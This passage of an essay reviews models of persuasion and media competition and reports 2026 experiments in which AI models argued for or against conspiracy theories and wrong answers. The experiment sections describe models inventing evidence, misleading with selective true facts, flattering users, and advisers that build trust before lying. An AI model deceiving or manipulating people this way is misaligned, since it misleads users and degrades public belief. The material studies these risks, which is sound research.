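- Above 0 but below 0.5, the judge acquits. The prosecutor gains by adding a test that moves some cases to 0 and the rest to 0.5. At 0.3 this wins him convictions in 60 per cent of cases.
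- From 0.5 up to anything short of 1, she convicts. The defence lawyer gains by adding a test that moves some cases to 1 and the rest to just under 0.5. At 0.8 this saves almost 40 per cent of his clients.
- At 0 or 1 she is certain, no evidence can move her, and neither lawyer can gain.

The judge must therefore end up certain in every case. Her beliefs still have to average 0.3, so she convicts 30 per cent of defendants, all of them guilty, and is now right every time. The prosecutor would have preferred 60 convictions in 100 cases and the defence lawyer none, but each can exploit any doubt that the other leaves.

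Some laboratory evidence suggests that people behave in roughly this way. Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* compared a single sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The single senders chose a noisy investigation, as the theory predicts, and the receivers followed its suggestions. The two competing senders revealed more in total, and whoever went first relied less on noise.

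### What rivals agree to leave unsaid

Gentzkow and Kamenica's general result covers any number of senders with any aims. Let v(μ) be a sender's expected payoff when the receiver's belief is μ, and let V(μ) be the most he could expect if he were free to supply further information from that point. In equilibrium, no sender can gain by changing only his own choice. With two or more senders, a distribution of final beliefs can arise in equilibrium exactly when v(μ) = V(μ) for every sender at every belief in the distribution, meaning that no sender would gain by adding information.

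Each additional sender might want to add something, so fewer beliefs pass the test when there are more senders or when their interests are more sharply opposed. But even directly opposed senders may not reveal everything. Imagine two commentators, one paid in proportion to the audience's confidence in a claim and the other in proportion to its doubt. New evidence does not change a rational audience's confidence on average, so neither commentator can expect to earn more by providing it. The trial works because the judge's decision has a threshold, which gives the lawyers a reason to provide evidence.

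Shared interests are a greater problem. Gentzkow and Kamenica change the trial so that the defendant is a confessed terrorist and the only question is whether the CIA got the confession legally or by torture. Both lawyers would prefer terrorist organisations not to learn about the CIA's methods, and c measures how much they care. If c is below 4, the judge still learns whether the confession was legal. If c is between 4 and 25, she can end up putting the chance that it was legal anywhere except between 1/2 − 1/√c and 1/2 + 1/√c. With c at 16, for example, competition may leave her at 0.25 or 0.75, and neither lawyer will tell her more. If c is above 25, neither lawyer wants to reveal anything.

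The same thing happens with advertising. Suppose there are three possibilities: two firms' products are both bad, both are good, or only the second firm's is good. The second firm wants consumers to believe the third possibility and the first firm doesn't, so in equilibrium consumers find out for certain whether it is true. If it isn't, they may never learn whether both products are good or both are bad. Cigarette makers in this position would compete hard over which brand was milder, but none would gain by telling smokers that every brand was dangerous.

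Competition can even leave the receiver worse off than a single sender would. In one example from *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017), two senders with identical aims want the receiver to learn about an important matter and stay ignorant of a trivial one. If both have revealed the trivial one, neither can undo this alone, and neither gains any longer by revealing the important one. A single sender would have revealed it. The paper describes the effect of competition on information as "ambiguous in general". Competition is guaranteed to reveal no less than collusion would only if each sender can supply any further information by himself, whatever the others have done.

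*On Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Senders* (Li and Norman, 2018) showed that an extra sender can reduce information if the senders speak in turn, if they cannot coordinate their evidence with one another's, or if they choose their policies at random. As an invented example of speaking in turn, suppose a town will build no bypass if it thinks the chance of heavy traffic is below 0.5, a narrow one if the chance is at least 0.5 but below 0.8, and a wide one if it is 0.8 or more. The town starts at 0.3. A firm that builds only narrow roads could publish a study that moves the town to 0.5 in 60 per cent of cases and to 0 in the rest. Now add a residents' group that opposes a narrow road but would accept a wide one or none. Whenever the town reaches 0.5, the group commissions another study, which moves the town to either 0.4 or 0.8, so the narrow road is never built. If the firm prefers no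 road to a wide one, which a competitor would build, it does better to publish nothing. The group accepts having no road, so it publishes nothing either. If the two had to publish simultaneously, they would not both stay silent, because the firm would gain by publishing its study if the group published nothing.

Two other models concern senders who promote their own products or proposals. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that each sender discloses more as the number of rivals grows, but that full disclosure arises only in the limit of infinitely many rivals. In Whitmeyer's *Dynamic Competitive Persuasion* (2018), two sellers compete over many periods for a series of buyers, and they give less information the longer they expect to compete.

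### Advisers with different biases

The makers of AI advisers are not opposed as neatly as two lawyers. A company may want to help its users and also to sell them something. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give a condition that suits such mixed motives better. A user has to choose an action a, and the best choice depends on a fact y that she doesn't know. Her utility u(a, y) is a number for how good the action is for her when the fact is y. She can consult k advisers who know more about y, and adviser i pursues its own utility Uᵢ(a, y). The condition requires weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, together with a constant c and an error ε, such that for every a and y

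| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε.

If some weighted mix of the advisers' goals matches the user's goals to within ε, then, subject to a condition explained below, she does almost as well in every equilibrium as she would with one perfectly aligned adviser. Her expected loss is at most 2ε, even if no single adviser's goals come close to hers.

Their example is a doctor who consults medical models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drug X is worth 60 points for one patient and drug Y is worth 80. Each company's model adds 30 points to its own drug and takes 30 off its rival's. X's model then values the drugs at 90 and 50, so by itself it would steer the doctor to the worse drug. Y's model values them at 30 and 110. The average of the two is 60 and 80, which matches the drugs' worth exactly, so ε is zero. But suppose there is also a drug Z whose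 maker has no model in the market, and both models mark it down by 30. The best mix now has an error of 15, and under the guarantee the doctor can still lose up to 30 points, which is enough for a good drug to go unmentioned.

The proof considers what happens if one adviser switches to the policy that a perfectly aligned adviser would follow. In equilibrium no adviser gains by switching, so the weighted sum of their gains from the switch is zero or less. Because of the condition on their goals, that sum is within 2ε of the user's own gain from the switch, so she has at most 2ε left to gain. The argument works only if the switch has the same effect whichever adviser makes it. This is true if an aligned adviser could teach her which action is best, or if she tries out all the advisers and then uses only the best one.

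The weights need only exist, and the user never has to work them out. She does have to know how each adviser behaves, because in the model she observes its policy before the conversation starts. People can learn something about this from experience and reviews, but companies revise their chatbots often, and a bias that appears in one conversation in a thousand is hard to notice. The condition also fails if the advisers share a bias. If every company earns more when users chat for longer, no mix of the companies' goals will cancel that out.

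Collina and colleagues tested whether suitable weights are likely to exist. They prompted a language model in 100 different wordings to rate films and compared the results with average human ratings. The best weighted mix had a squared error 71 per cent lower than the best single version, but a simple average did worse than the best single version. For 1,000 ethical judgements the best mix cut the error by 52 per cent, although the "human" judgements there came from the same language model with the original prompt. Rewordings of one prompt probably err in more varied ways than companies with similar business models, so the experiment may overstate how well a real market would work. Real companies also might not find an equilibrium. Yachbes and Tardos cite a proof that even working out one sender's best policy against its rivals is, in general, computationally intractable.

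Most advisers serve many people with different goals. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, compared advisers that can treat each user differently with advisers that must follow one policy for everyone. If advisers can personalise, a similar condition on the mix of goals ensures that every user does nearly as well as she would with an aligned adviser that had only the information the companies share. If they can't, she may learn nothing. Suppose there are two advisers and two users, A and B. The first adviser gains 1/3 if A acts on good information and 2/3 if B is so uninformed that she doesn't act, while the second adviser's preferences are the other way round. Under a single policy, both advisers stay silent, because each gets 2/3 when neither user acts and would get only 1/3 by informing both. With personalised policies,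 the first adviser can inform A and the second can inform B.

Personalised campaign messages are hard for opponents to rebut, but personalisation helps when advisers compete because each user sees what every adviser would offer her and picks the best. A voter who receives a targeted advert cannot make that comparison. An adviser that withholds something useful from a user risks losing her to another that provides it.

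### Stories that fit too well

In all these models the receiver knows what the evidence means, but persuaders often agree on the facts and compete over how to interpret them. Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam's *Using Models to Persuade* (2021) studies receivers who hear several stories about the same past data, adopt the one that makes the data most probable, and use it to make predictions. Although this rule seems sensible, it can favour a false story even when receivers also hear the true one.

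Suppose an investment fund lost money for three years and then made money for three. The fund actually has the same unknown chance of profit every year. If every value of that chance is equally likely at the outset, the probability of this record is 1/140. A salesman says that a change of strategy after the third year turned the fund into a different business. Under his story, the losing and winning years each have their own unknown chance of profit, and the probability of the record is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. His story makes the record almost nine times as likely, and it raises the estimated chance of a profit next year from 1/2 to 4/5.

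The salesman has an advantage because he chose his story after seeing the record, whereas an honest rival has to tell the truth however badly it fits. Unlike an investor who judges by fit alone, a careful investor would also ask how plausible the story was beforehand. If only one fund in ten ever changes in this way, and the change is equally likely to come after any of the first five years, the salesman's story starts with a probability of 1/50. Taking that into account, the true story is about five times as likely as his.

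Adding more persuaders doesn't solve the problem. According to Schwartzstein and Sunderam, competition pushes them towards stories that fit the data even better, and these tend to move beliefs less. If a story implies that the fund's record was bound to happen whatever the fund's quality, it fits perfectly but gives the investor no information about that quality. After hearing the debate, she may believe what she believed before and have learned nothing from six years of data.

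### A propagandist who shares only real results

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner, 2020) models the strategy that tobacco companies used against medical research. In the model, scientists run experiments to compare two options, one slightly better than the other, and share the results. Policymakers run no experiments and rely on the results that reach them. A propagandist passes on to the policymakers only those of the scientists' genuine results that favour the worse option. In many simulations, the scientists converge on the truth while the policymakers become confident that the worse option is better.

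A propagandist can mislead a policymaker using only genuine studies. Suppose a new treatment works 55 per cent of the time, the old one works 50 per cent of the time, and each study of the new one has ten patients. By chance, about 26 per cent of the studies will record fewer than five successes, and these will average about 3.5. If the policymaker is trying to decide whether the new treatment's true rate is 55 or 45 per cent, each of these studies counts about three times as heavily against it as a typical study counts in its favour. Suppose there are 100 studies. If he reads 20 himself and the propagandist forwards the 21 or so unfavourable ones among the other 80, the forwarded studies will weigh about three times as heavily against the better treatment as his own 20 weigh in its favour.

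Larger studies are a partial defence. Only about 13 per cent of studies with 100 patients would point the wrong way, and fewer than one in a thousand studies with 1,000 patients would. The propagandist therefore benefits when scientists do many small studies instead of a few large ones, even if all the scientists are honest.

The policymaker's mistake is to treat the forwarded studies as a fair sample. If he knew the propagandist's aim, he could reason like the sceptical car buyer and assume that the studies he had not seen were less favourable to the propagandist's case. Seeing the other 59 studies would also correct his mistake, but someone would need a motive to send them and a way to reach him. The scientists in the model don't do this because they are busy with their experiments.

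### What the formal case assumes

Competition protects the receiver in these models only under conditions that a real audience may not meet.

1. The receiver updates correctly. Little (2023), in an overview of formal work on persuasion, restricts the analysis to receivers who understand the speaker's strategy and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Investors who pick the best-fitting story fall short of this, and experiments show how far ordinary audiences do.
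2. She hears everyone. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that listening costs nothing, so that no sender can drown out another with useless messages and the worst he can do is to provide no information. They say that their main results require this. A sender who can generate unlimited text, or pay for a place at the top of a feed, can do much worse than stay silent.
3. She knows what the senders want. Without this knowledge she cannot tell a neutral guide from an advocate or a fair sample from a selected one. Sharply opposed senders can make up for her ignorance, as Milgrom and Roberts showed, but only if both of them reach her.
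4. The senders' interests are opposed, or at least different enough for their biases to cancel out. Experimenters who set two AI debaters against each other arrange this in advance. In a market nobody does, and companies that compete fiercely for customers may still all prefer to keep quiet about the same thing.

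## How far real audiences seek the truth

The judge in the trial model wants the truth because she has to decide the case. Most people who see a campaign advert or scroll past a headline have no comparable decision to make, and some would rather hear that they were right. More competition between speakers may only give such an audience more of what it already likes.

### What one voter gains by being right

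In the town voting on whether to privatise its water supply, suppose, again with invented numbers, that the better outcome is worth £1,000 to one resident, and that ten hours of reading would raise her chance of picking the right side from 50 to 80 per cent. If the decision were hers alone, the reading would be worth 0.3 × £1,000, or £300. But her vote matters only if the other votes are tied. If the chance of a tie is 1 in 10,000, the reading is worth 3 pence. If her time is worth £10 an hour, the reading costs her £100, so it would be worthwhile only if her vote had at least a one in three chance of deciding the result.

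Economists call her choice not to read "rational ignorance", an idea that goes back to Anthony Downs's work on democracy in the 1950s. She need not be lazy or unintelligent, and she might well spend the same ten hours comparing used cars, because that decision is hers alone and she keeps the whole £300.

The calculation leaves out her neighbours. If 20,000 of them would each gain £1,000 too, and she values their gains as much as her own, the reading is worth about £600 and she should do it. It is still just about worth doing if she gives their gains a sixth of the weight of her own. Public-spirited people therefore have good reason to study, but news sellers cannot count on that. Brandeis called public discussion a political duty, but on these numbers self-interest would not lead people to perform it.

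A resident who does no reading may still vote, relying on whatever takes no effort, such as a friend's opinion, a headline or a chatbot's short summary. She would prefer a true answer to a false one if neither took any effort, but she won't work to find out which is true. Anyone who controls the sources she relies on can therefore mislead her easily.

Rational ignorance cannot explain why someone would turn down information that takes no money, time or effort to get. People who do that must want something from the news besides accuracy.

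### News for readers who like agreement

In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) imagine two reports of official figures showing a rise in unemployment from 6.1 to 6.3 per cent, neither of which contains a false statement. One, headlined "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new rate without the old one, quotes an economist who blames the government, and carries a photograph of a queue for benefits. The other, "Turnaround in Sight", mentions a rise of 0.2 points without giving the rate and quotes a cheerful stock market strategist.

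In their model, a publisher receives data d and adds a slant s, so that the published report is n = d + s. A reader who believes b and pays a price P gets satisfaction of

u − c·s² − k·(n − b)² − P,

where u is what news is worth to her, c measures how much she dislikes slant and k measures how much she likes agreement. If k is zero, publishers never slant, whether or not they have a rival. If k is above zero, the report that pleases her most is n = (k·b + c·d)/(c + k), an average of what she believes and what the data show. Suppose c and k are equal, the data stand at 2 and every reader expects 6. A single publisher will report 4. A second publisher who enters the market will also report 4 and charge less for it. Competition drives the price down to zero and leaves the slant as it was, which is what Goldman and Cox's objection would lead one to expect.

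If readers disagree with one another, competition makes the slant worse. Suppose beliefs range evenly from −4 to 4 and the data are still at 2. One publisher serving everybody aims at the middle and reports 1. Two publishers aim at −6 and 6, beyond their most extreme readers, and report −2 and 4. They move this far apart to avoid a price war, since a small discount wins many readers from a similar paper but few from a very different one.

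Someone who bought both papers could put the facts back together, since one publisher leaves out the good news and the other leaves out the bad. Mullainathan and Shleifer call her the conscientious reader, and they assume there are too few like her to affect what publishers print. She has to do twice the reading and, by the voter's calculation, has little reason to. Her method also fails where all readers share a belief, as they may about a foreign rival, because both publishers then omit the same facts.

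The model also shows how spin can work. A politician who releases a fact first can shape what readers believe, and publishers will slant later stories towards that belief even if they have no political preferences.

People may choose newspapers they agree with because they like agreement or because they think those papers are more accurate. Someone who wants only the truth and is confident that a bridge is safe has some reason to distrust a newspaper that reports it is collapsing. To tell the two motives apart, researchers need cases in which people seeking truth would behave differently from people seeking comfort.

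### Why people shop for reasons

Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that people like to have their views confirmed. Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, explains why they might. Beliefs guide people's actions, but some also comfort them, and others show friends and colleagues whose side they are on. Someone whose friends and colleagues all support one party may lose their approval by concluding that the other party ran the economy better. Her vote will almost certainly not decide the election, so being wrong does her very little harm, and the social reward can easily outweigh it.

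People cannot simply decide to believe what suits them. No amount of money could make anyone believe that the moon is made of cheese. People need reasons that seem to them to bear on whether a belief is true. Williams conjectures that this is because they may have to defend their beliefs in an argument.

Finding good reasons for a belief takes work, and when many people want to hold the same belief, others can benefit from doing that work for them. Newspapers, commentators and people with a video channel supply arguments and well-chosen facts, and their audiences reward them with money, attention or admiration. Williams calls this a rationalisation market, where a rationalisation is information that someone creates or selects to support a belief people want for other reasons. Producers compete on quality, much as defence lawyers do. Few producers or audience members would describe it this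 way, since they think of it as news.

A rationalisation is useless if its audience knows it is false. Many rationalisations can be built from true information, however. US newspapers with mostly Democratic readers, for instance, give more space to scandals involving Republicans, and papers with mostly Republican readers give more space to scandals involving Democrats.

People want more reasons for a belief when it comes under attack. If historians publish new evidence of a nation's crimes, patriots will want answers to it, and writers who can supply them will find a larger market. This is a problem for anyone who recommends more speech as a remedy, because a good rebuttal may mainly create work for writers who answer it, while the patriots need only listen to the answers.

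On a simpler story, audiences are gullible and believe whatever reaches them. Williams's account predicts several things that this story does not.

- Partisans should make an effort to avoid the other side. Jeremy Frimer and colleagues found in 2017 that they will pay to do so. Gullible people would have no view to protect, and people who only wanted accurate information would not pay to receive less of it.
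- A newspaper's slant should follow its readers' politics more than its owner's. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found this among US daily papers. Allowing for geography and readership, two papers with the same owner were no more alike than two picked at random.
- Partisans should be able to give up a false claim without giving up the cause it served. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that people who accepted a fact-checker's correction supported their candidate as much as before.

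Other evidence fits either story more easily. The US federal deficit more than halved during Bill Clinton's first term, yet moderately well-informed Republicans were more wrong about it than the least informed. They may have been collecting reasons to dislike a Democratic president, or they may have believed more propaganda because they heard more of it. Republican voters also largely accepted their party's reversal on trade under Donald Trump. This looks like gullibility, but Williams thinks they held their views on trade lightly. Right-wing media kept supplying arguments against the Democrats throughout, and these supported the belief that readers wanted to keep.

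Williams describes the theory as speculative, and most of his evidence comes from American party politics. He also accepts that partisan media can inflame the loyalties they depend on. He expected supply to be limited because good reasons are hard to produce and a reputation for providing them takes time to earn. Chatbots make good reasons easier to produce but do less to speed up earning a reputation.

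### The case that people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he sets out the argument of his book *Not Born Yesterday*, starting with evolution. If listening to others had harmed people on average, they would have evolved to stop. Humans take in far more information from one another than any other ape does, so they must be reasonably good at telling useful messages from harmful ones. Even enemies can communicate if a signal is hard to fake. Some gazelles jump on the spot when they see wild dogs. Sick or injured gazelles can't do this, so the dogs can treat it as a reliable sign that the animal would outrun them.

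According to Mercier, people compare what they hear with what they already believe. They reject a message that clashes with their beliefs unless it comes with a good argument or from someone they trust. Trust depends on whether the speaker is likely to know and on what the speaker stands to gain. When people estimate the length of the Nile and then learn another person's guess, they move about a third of the way towards it on average, and further if the other person can explain how they know. Tired or distracted people mostly stop changing their minds, whereas they would believe more if people were gullible.

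Mass persuasion has little effect against these defences. Mercier estimates that flyers and automated calls have a net effect close to zero on US presidential elections. In Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation*, he also says that partisans who have already made up their minds consume 80 to 90 per cent of online misinformation.

Mercier thinks it sensible to ignore most messages that contradict one's views, because nobody can question an advert or ask a poster for its evidence. He accepts that this has a drawback, since people who refuse vaccines or believe that an election was stolen have usually heard the accurate version and rejected it. He considers such rejection a bigger problem than credulity. A vigilant population would therefore be hard to manipulate, but just as hard to correct through counterspeech once a manipulator had succeeded.

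This protection has gaps. Mercier says that people are less vigilant about beliefs that have no practical consequences for them. Because one vote rarely decides an election, that includes many political beliefs. A critic in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* grants that responding to minor cues does not make people gullible, but says it creates an opportunity for manipulation. A shopper loses nothing by taking the nearer of two identical toothpastes, but its manufacturer gains a lot if many shoppers do the same. Similarly, a campaign that persuades only one voter in a hundred may still win a close election.

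Judgements of trust also depend on information that a manipulator can falsify. Residents who wrongly think the water company's chatbot is neutral have checked the speaker's interests, as Mercier says people do, but reached the wrong conclusion. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, Williams similarly says that a perfectly rational person can end up with false beliefs after seeing selective evidence or trusting the wrong people. He is arguing against commentators who describe bad ideas as "mind viruses" that infect passive hosts.

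### Puzzles that groups solve and individuals fail

The best evidence that arguments can change people's minds comes from logic puzzles. In the Wason selection task, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show, say, E, K, 4 and 7. Participants choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right choice is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. When Moshman and Geil gave the task to college students in 1998, the success rate was about 10 per cent for students working alone and 70 to 80 per cent after discussion in small groups. Maciejovsky and Budescu found a smaller rise in 2007, from 9 to 50 per cent.

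These results might mean only that people copy whoever seems confident. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested this with 226 students in 12 groups of about 19. In one of their puzzles, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that it is impossible to tell, but the answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at John, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

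All the students first worked alone for about five minutes. In six groups, they then discussed the puzzle with their neighbours. In the other six, they could see their neighbours' answers but not speak. The share of right answers rose steeply in the groups that talked, but in the silent groups it grew no faster than when people worked alone. The right answer spread even in a group where only 2 of 14 students had it at first and in another where only 3 of 24 did, although many of those who were wrong had rated their confidence at 10 out of 10. In one group, nobody had the right answer when the discussion began or when it ended.

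Claidière and colleagues then replaced the discussion with a single written argument, which is closer to what a newspaper or a post offers. Among people who had started with the usual wrong answer, 49.6 per cent changed to the right one after reading a complete argument and 22.2 per cent after reading an incomplete one. Convinced readers then wrote their own arguments, which the researchers passed on to other readers, and the arguments were still as convincing after several rounds. A sound argument can therefore keep persuading people in a medium that allows no reply, though it fails to correct about half of the readers who start out wrong.

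### What the groups had that audiences lack

The students all wanted to find the right answer, and the experimenters had told them to reach agreement. A shared aim may not be essential, however. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, Maciejovsky and Budescu also had people bid against each other in auctions based on the selection task, so their interests conflicted. The bidders learned as much as members of cooperative groups did, because prices combined what each bidder knew and payoffs showed them when they were wrong. It seems to matter most that people gain by being right and find out when they are wrong, but voters usually have neither advantage.

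Direct reply matters because people get stuck in different places. A student who can't see why Linda's marital status makes no difference can say so, and a neighbour can explain that step. A broadcaster or newspaper has to guess where its audience will get stuck. Chatbots can also reply directly, which on this evidence should make them unusually good at spreading a sound argument. Experiments on AI persuaders would need to test whether it also helps them spread an unsound one.

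The puzzles have a demonstrable answer, so anyone who follows the argument can see that it is right, whoever presents it. Few political questions are like this. People judging whether privatisation will lower water bills, for example, have to rely on forecasts, other towns' experience and whoever they trust to report it. When the argument can't settle the matter, people fall back on their existing beliefs and the speaker's reputation, and a group may follow its most confident member.

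*The real marketplace of ideas* (1996) argued that research on small groups cast "grave doubts" on the marketplace claim that open debate maximises truth. In a later review of the research, Moshman concludes that groups are sometimes more rational than any of their members and sometimes less, depending on their size and circumstances.

### Which questions people want answered correctly

The premise that people want the truth holds best when they act on a belief themselves and soon find out whether it was right, because Holmes's reason for the premise applies there. Competing sources serve people well in these cases, and a source that misleads them loses their business. Even then, the desire for comfort can interfere, as in Williams's example of an addict who may avoid recognising a drug problem because she would then have to do something about it.

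Most people would like to be right about public questions that do not affect anyone's loyalties, such as how a town should run its water supply, but they will not work to find the answer. Competition between ideas helps them only if a good answer reaches them with almost no effort on their part, so much depends on who controls what they see. They also have few beliefs against which to check whether a message is plausible. Persuasive technology therefore has the most room to mislead them on these questions, especially if it uses accurate but selective facts and hides its sponsor.

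When an opinion shows which side a person is on, people want reasons to keep it, and competition supplies better ones. These audiences resist manipulators from the other side well but are vulnerable to those on their own. Technical questions can also become tied to group loyalty, as global warming and genetically modified crops have in the United States, where Williams reports that people who follow politics closely often disagree more about the facts than others do. Anyone who wants to stop the public from changing its mind therefore has a reason to make a technical question a matter of group loyalty.

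## Experiments on whether true claims beat false ones

When an opinion shows which side someone is on, both sides can find good reasons for what they already believe. Truth then prevails only if it gives its advocates an advantage over equally skilled opponents. In the Slate Star Codex post *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), Scott Alexander calls a method of winning people over symmetric if it serves anyone equally well, and asymmetric if it works better for those who are right. He thinks violence, rhetoric and moving documentaries are symmetric. A public health institute can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and was saved by tobacco-funded research. If the films are equally well made, both will convince people. Alexander writes that a side relying on such methods can at best "win by coincidence".

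Alexander's asymmetric method is logical debate under demanding conditions. Two people must exchange views directly. Both must have chosen to take part, respect each other and accept that they might be wrong. They must stay on the subject, with no audience keeping score. He admits that this is slow and works only on people willing to talk in good faith.

He argued for the distinction but did not test it. A test needs equally skilled advocates on both sides, which is hard to arrange with people but easier with AI, because researchers can give the same model opposite instructions. The truth advantage is how much further the model moves people towards a truth than towards a falsehood. It could be negative, since a liar can invent whatever would persuade best.

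### The same chatbot for and against a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether true claims beat false ones in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. The participant then discussed the theory with an AI model instructed to argue either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

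In the first study, 1,092 participants talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to invent evidence on either side. Average belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. Chance could easily explain the difference between these effects. In the second study, GPT-4o with its usual safeguards had similar effects, lowering belief by 12.9 points and raising it by 11.9. It tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations in which it had been told to.

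When the standard model promoted a theory, the fact-check rated 23 per cent of its relevant claims false, compared with less than 5 per cent when it argued against the theory. Participants still rated its arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative. The researchers argue that this is because people cannot check facts during a conversation, so an invented fact persuades them as well as a real one. They add that the promoting model was agreeing with something the participant already half believed, which may have made it seem more helpful.

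The averages don't show how individual changes differed in size. In the first study, belief moved by 40 points or more for 16 per cent of the people who heard the case against their theory, but for only 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. The promoter convinced many people that there might be something in the theory, while the opponent convinced fewer people but led more of them to give it up almost completely.

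True claims also did better when participants considered what they would post publicly. In the fourth study, which used four of the strongest models then available, 1,272 people wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After people heard the case against a theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Hearing the case in favour did much less. The share who would post in support rose by about 9 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4, which could be chance, and by less with Gemini 3 Pro, although these three models had raised private belief by 16 to 23 points. People may fear for their reputations if they repeat something false. Nobody published anything, but if real behaviour is similar, most people persuaded of a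 falsehood would keep quiet about it. In Sparrow and Goodin's market for adherents, ideas spread when converts recruit others, so this silence would slow the falsehood's spread.

In the third study, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against a conspiracy theory lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but arguing for one now raised belief by only 4.6 points. The increase was smaller partly because the model failed to promote the theory in 15 per cent of the conversations where it was meant to, often because the accurate facts led it to argue against the theory. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points. When the model did promote the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its earlier effect while making very few false claims, by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A rule against false statements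 therefore gives the truth only a modest advantage, because a model can still persuade people of a false theory with selected facts.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went further without any such rule. In the fourth study, the instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence. The other three models promoted the conspiracy theories in 88 to 97 per cent of conversations, but GPT-5.2 did so in only 21 per cent. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points among people assigned to hear the case for it. Anyone who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory would have chosen another model. This advantage for truth comes from one supplier's decision, and an audience cannot count on every supplier to make it.

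After the deceptive conversations, participants read that the AI had probably misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. In the first study, this cut belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the experiment. Conditions favored the correction, which reached every participant within minutes and came from a model that had the full transcript and the persuader's secret instructions. Critics of a real campaign seldom have either.

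### Advisers who are always wrong

Participants in those studies used the chatbot once, while people who use an assistant every day might learn whether to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They gave people 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The adviser was right in all of the first four conversations for some participants and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, so that the researchers could see how much its record mattered.

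Without feedback, the adviser's record did not matter. In one experiment, participants felt unsure about the fifth question, and 90 per cent of them gave way to an adviser that had been right on the previous four. When the adviser had been wrong on all four, 89 per cent gave way. In another experiment, the adviser argued for the wrong answer to a question that each participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent. It persuaded 38 per cent of people if it had been right before and 48 per cent if it had been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

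Participants distinguished between the advisers when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. The adviser with the bad record now persuaded only 21 per cent to abandon a correct answer they had been almost certain of, but the one with the good record persuaded 67 per cent. Feedback protects people from an adviser that has always been bad, but a manipulator can exploit it by giving honest advice for a while and then lying when it matters.

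Jones and colleagues also pooled the conversations in which an AI adviser argued against the participant's answer and whether it was right could not be judged from its record. When participants had been 50 per cent confident in their answer, the adviser was only about one percentage point more likely to win them over if it was arguing for the truth. When they had been 90 per cent confident, the advantage of truth was about 17 points. The advantage grew almost entirely because people who had been right were harder to win over when they were confident. False arguments won over an estimated 82 per cent of them at 50 per cent confidence and 60 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. Confidence made less difference among people who had been wrong, and true arguments won over an estimated 83 and 77 per cent of them respectively.

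True claims therefore did better mainly because some listeners already knew enough to resist the false ones. This fits Mercier's view that people check what they hear against what they already believe. It also means that true claims have hardly any advantage on questions the audience knows little about, including many public questions.

Conversation seems to help people use what they know. In one experiment, some participants had no discussion and saw only a line stating that one of the answers was correct. Among those who got no feedback, people who disagreed with the line accepted it 25 per cent of the time when it was true and 32 per cent when it was false. In full conversations, the figures were 81 per cent for true claims and 48 per cent for false ones. The students given logic puzzles also did better when they could talk.

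Part of the advantage for true answers arose because the AI advisers sometimes gave up the false position they had been assigned. They did so in 8 per cent of conversations about a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 about a true one. One question asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day is half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, and models that had to argue for day 5 gave up more than half the time. When Jones and colleagues left out the conversations in which advisers gave up, the truth advantage for AI advisers shrank and fell just short of statistical significance. In the last experiment they used a newer model, GPT-5, which didn't give up once in 702 conversations.

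Some participants in that experiment had a human adviser instead. Human advisers persuaded 65 per cent of listeners when they argued for a true answer and 33 per cent when they argued for a false one. The figures for GPT-5 were 78 and 63 per cent, although the sample was too small to establish that the gap was wider for people. Human advisers did worst when they argued for a false answer they believed was wrong, persuading 26 per cent. If true claims have always succeeded partly because people are bad at defending what they don't believe, persuasive technology removes that advantage.

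The researchers also looked for tactics associated with success in the AI advisers' conversations. Flattery had the most consistent association, even when they counted only flattery in the adviser's first message, but an experiment would have to vary flattery to show that it caused the success. Flattery is symmetric in Alexander's terms, as a documentary is, because it can promote false claims as well as true ones.

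### One voice that may be right or wrong

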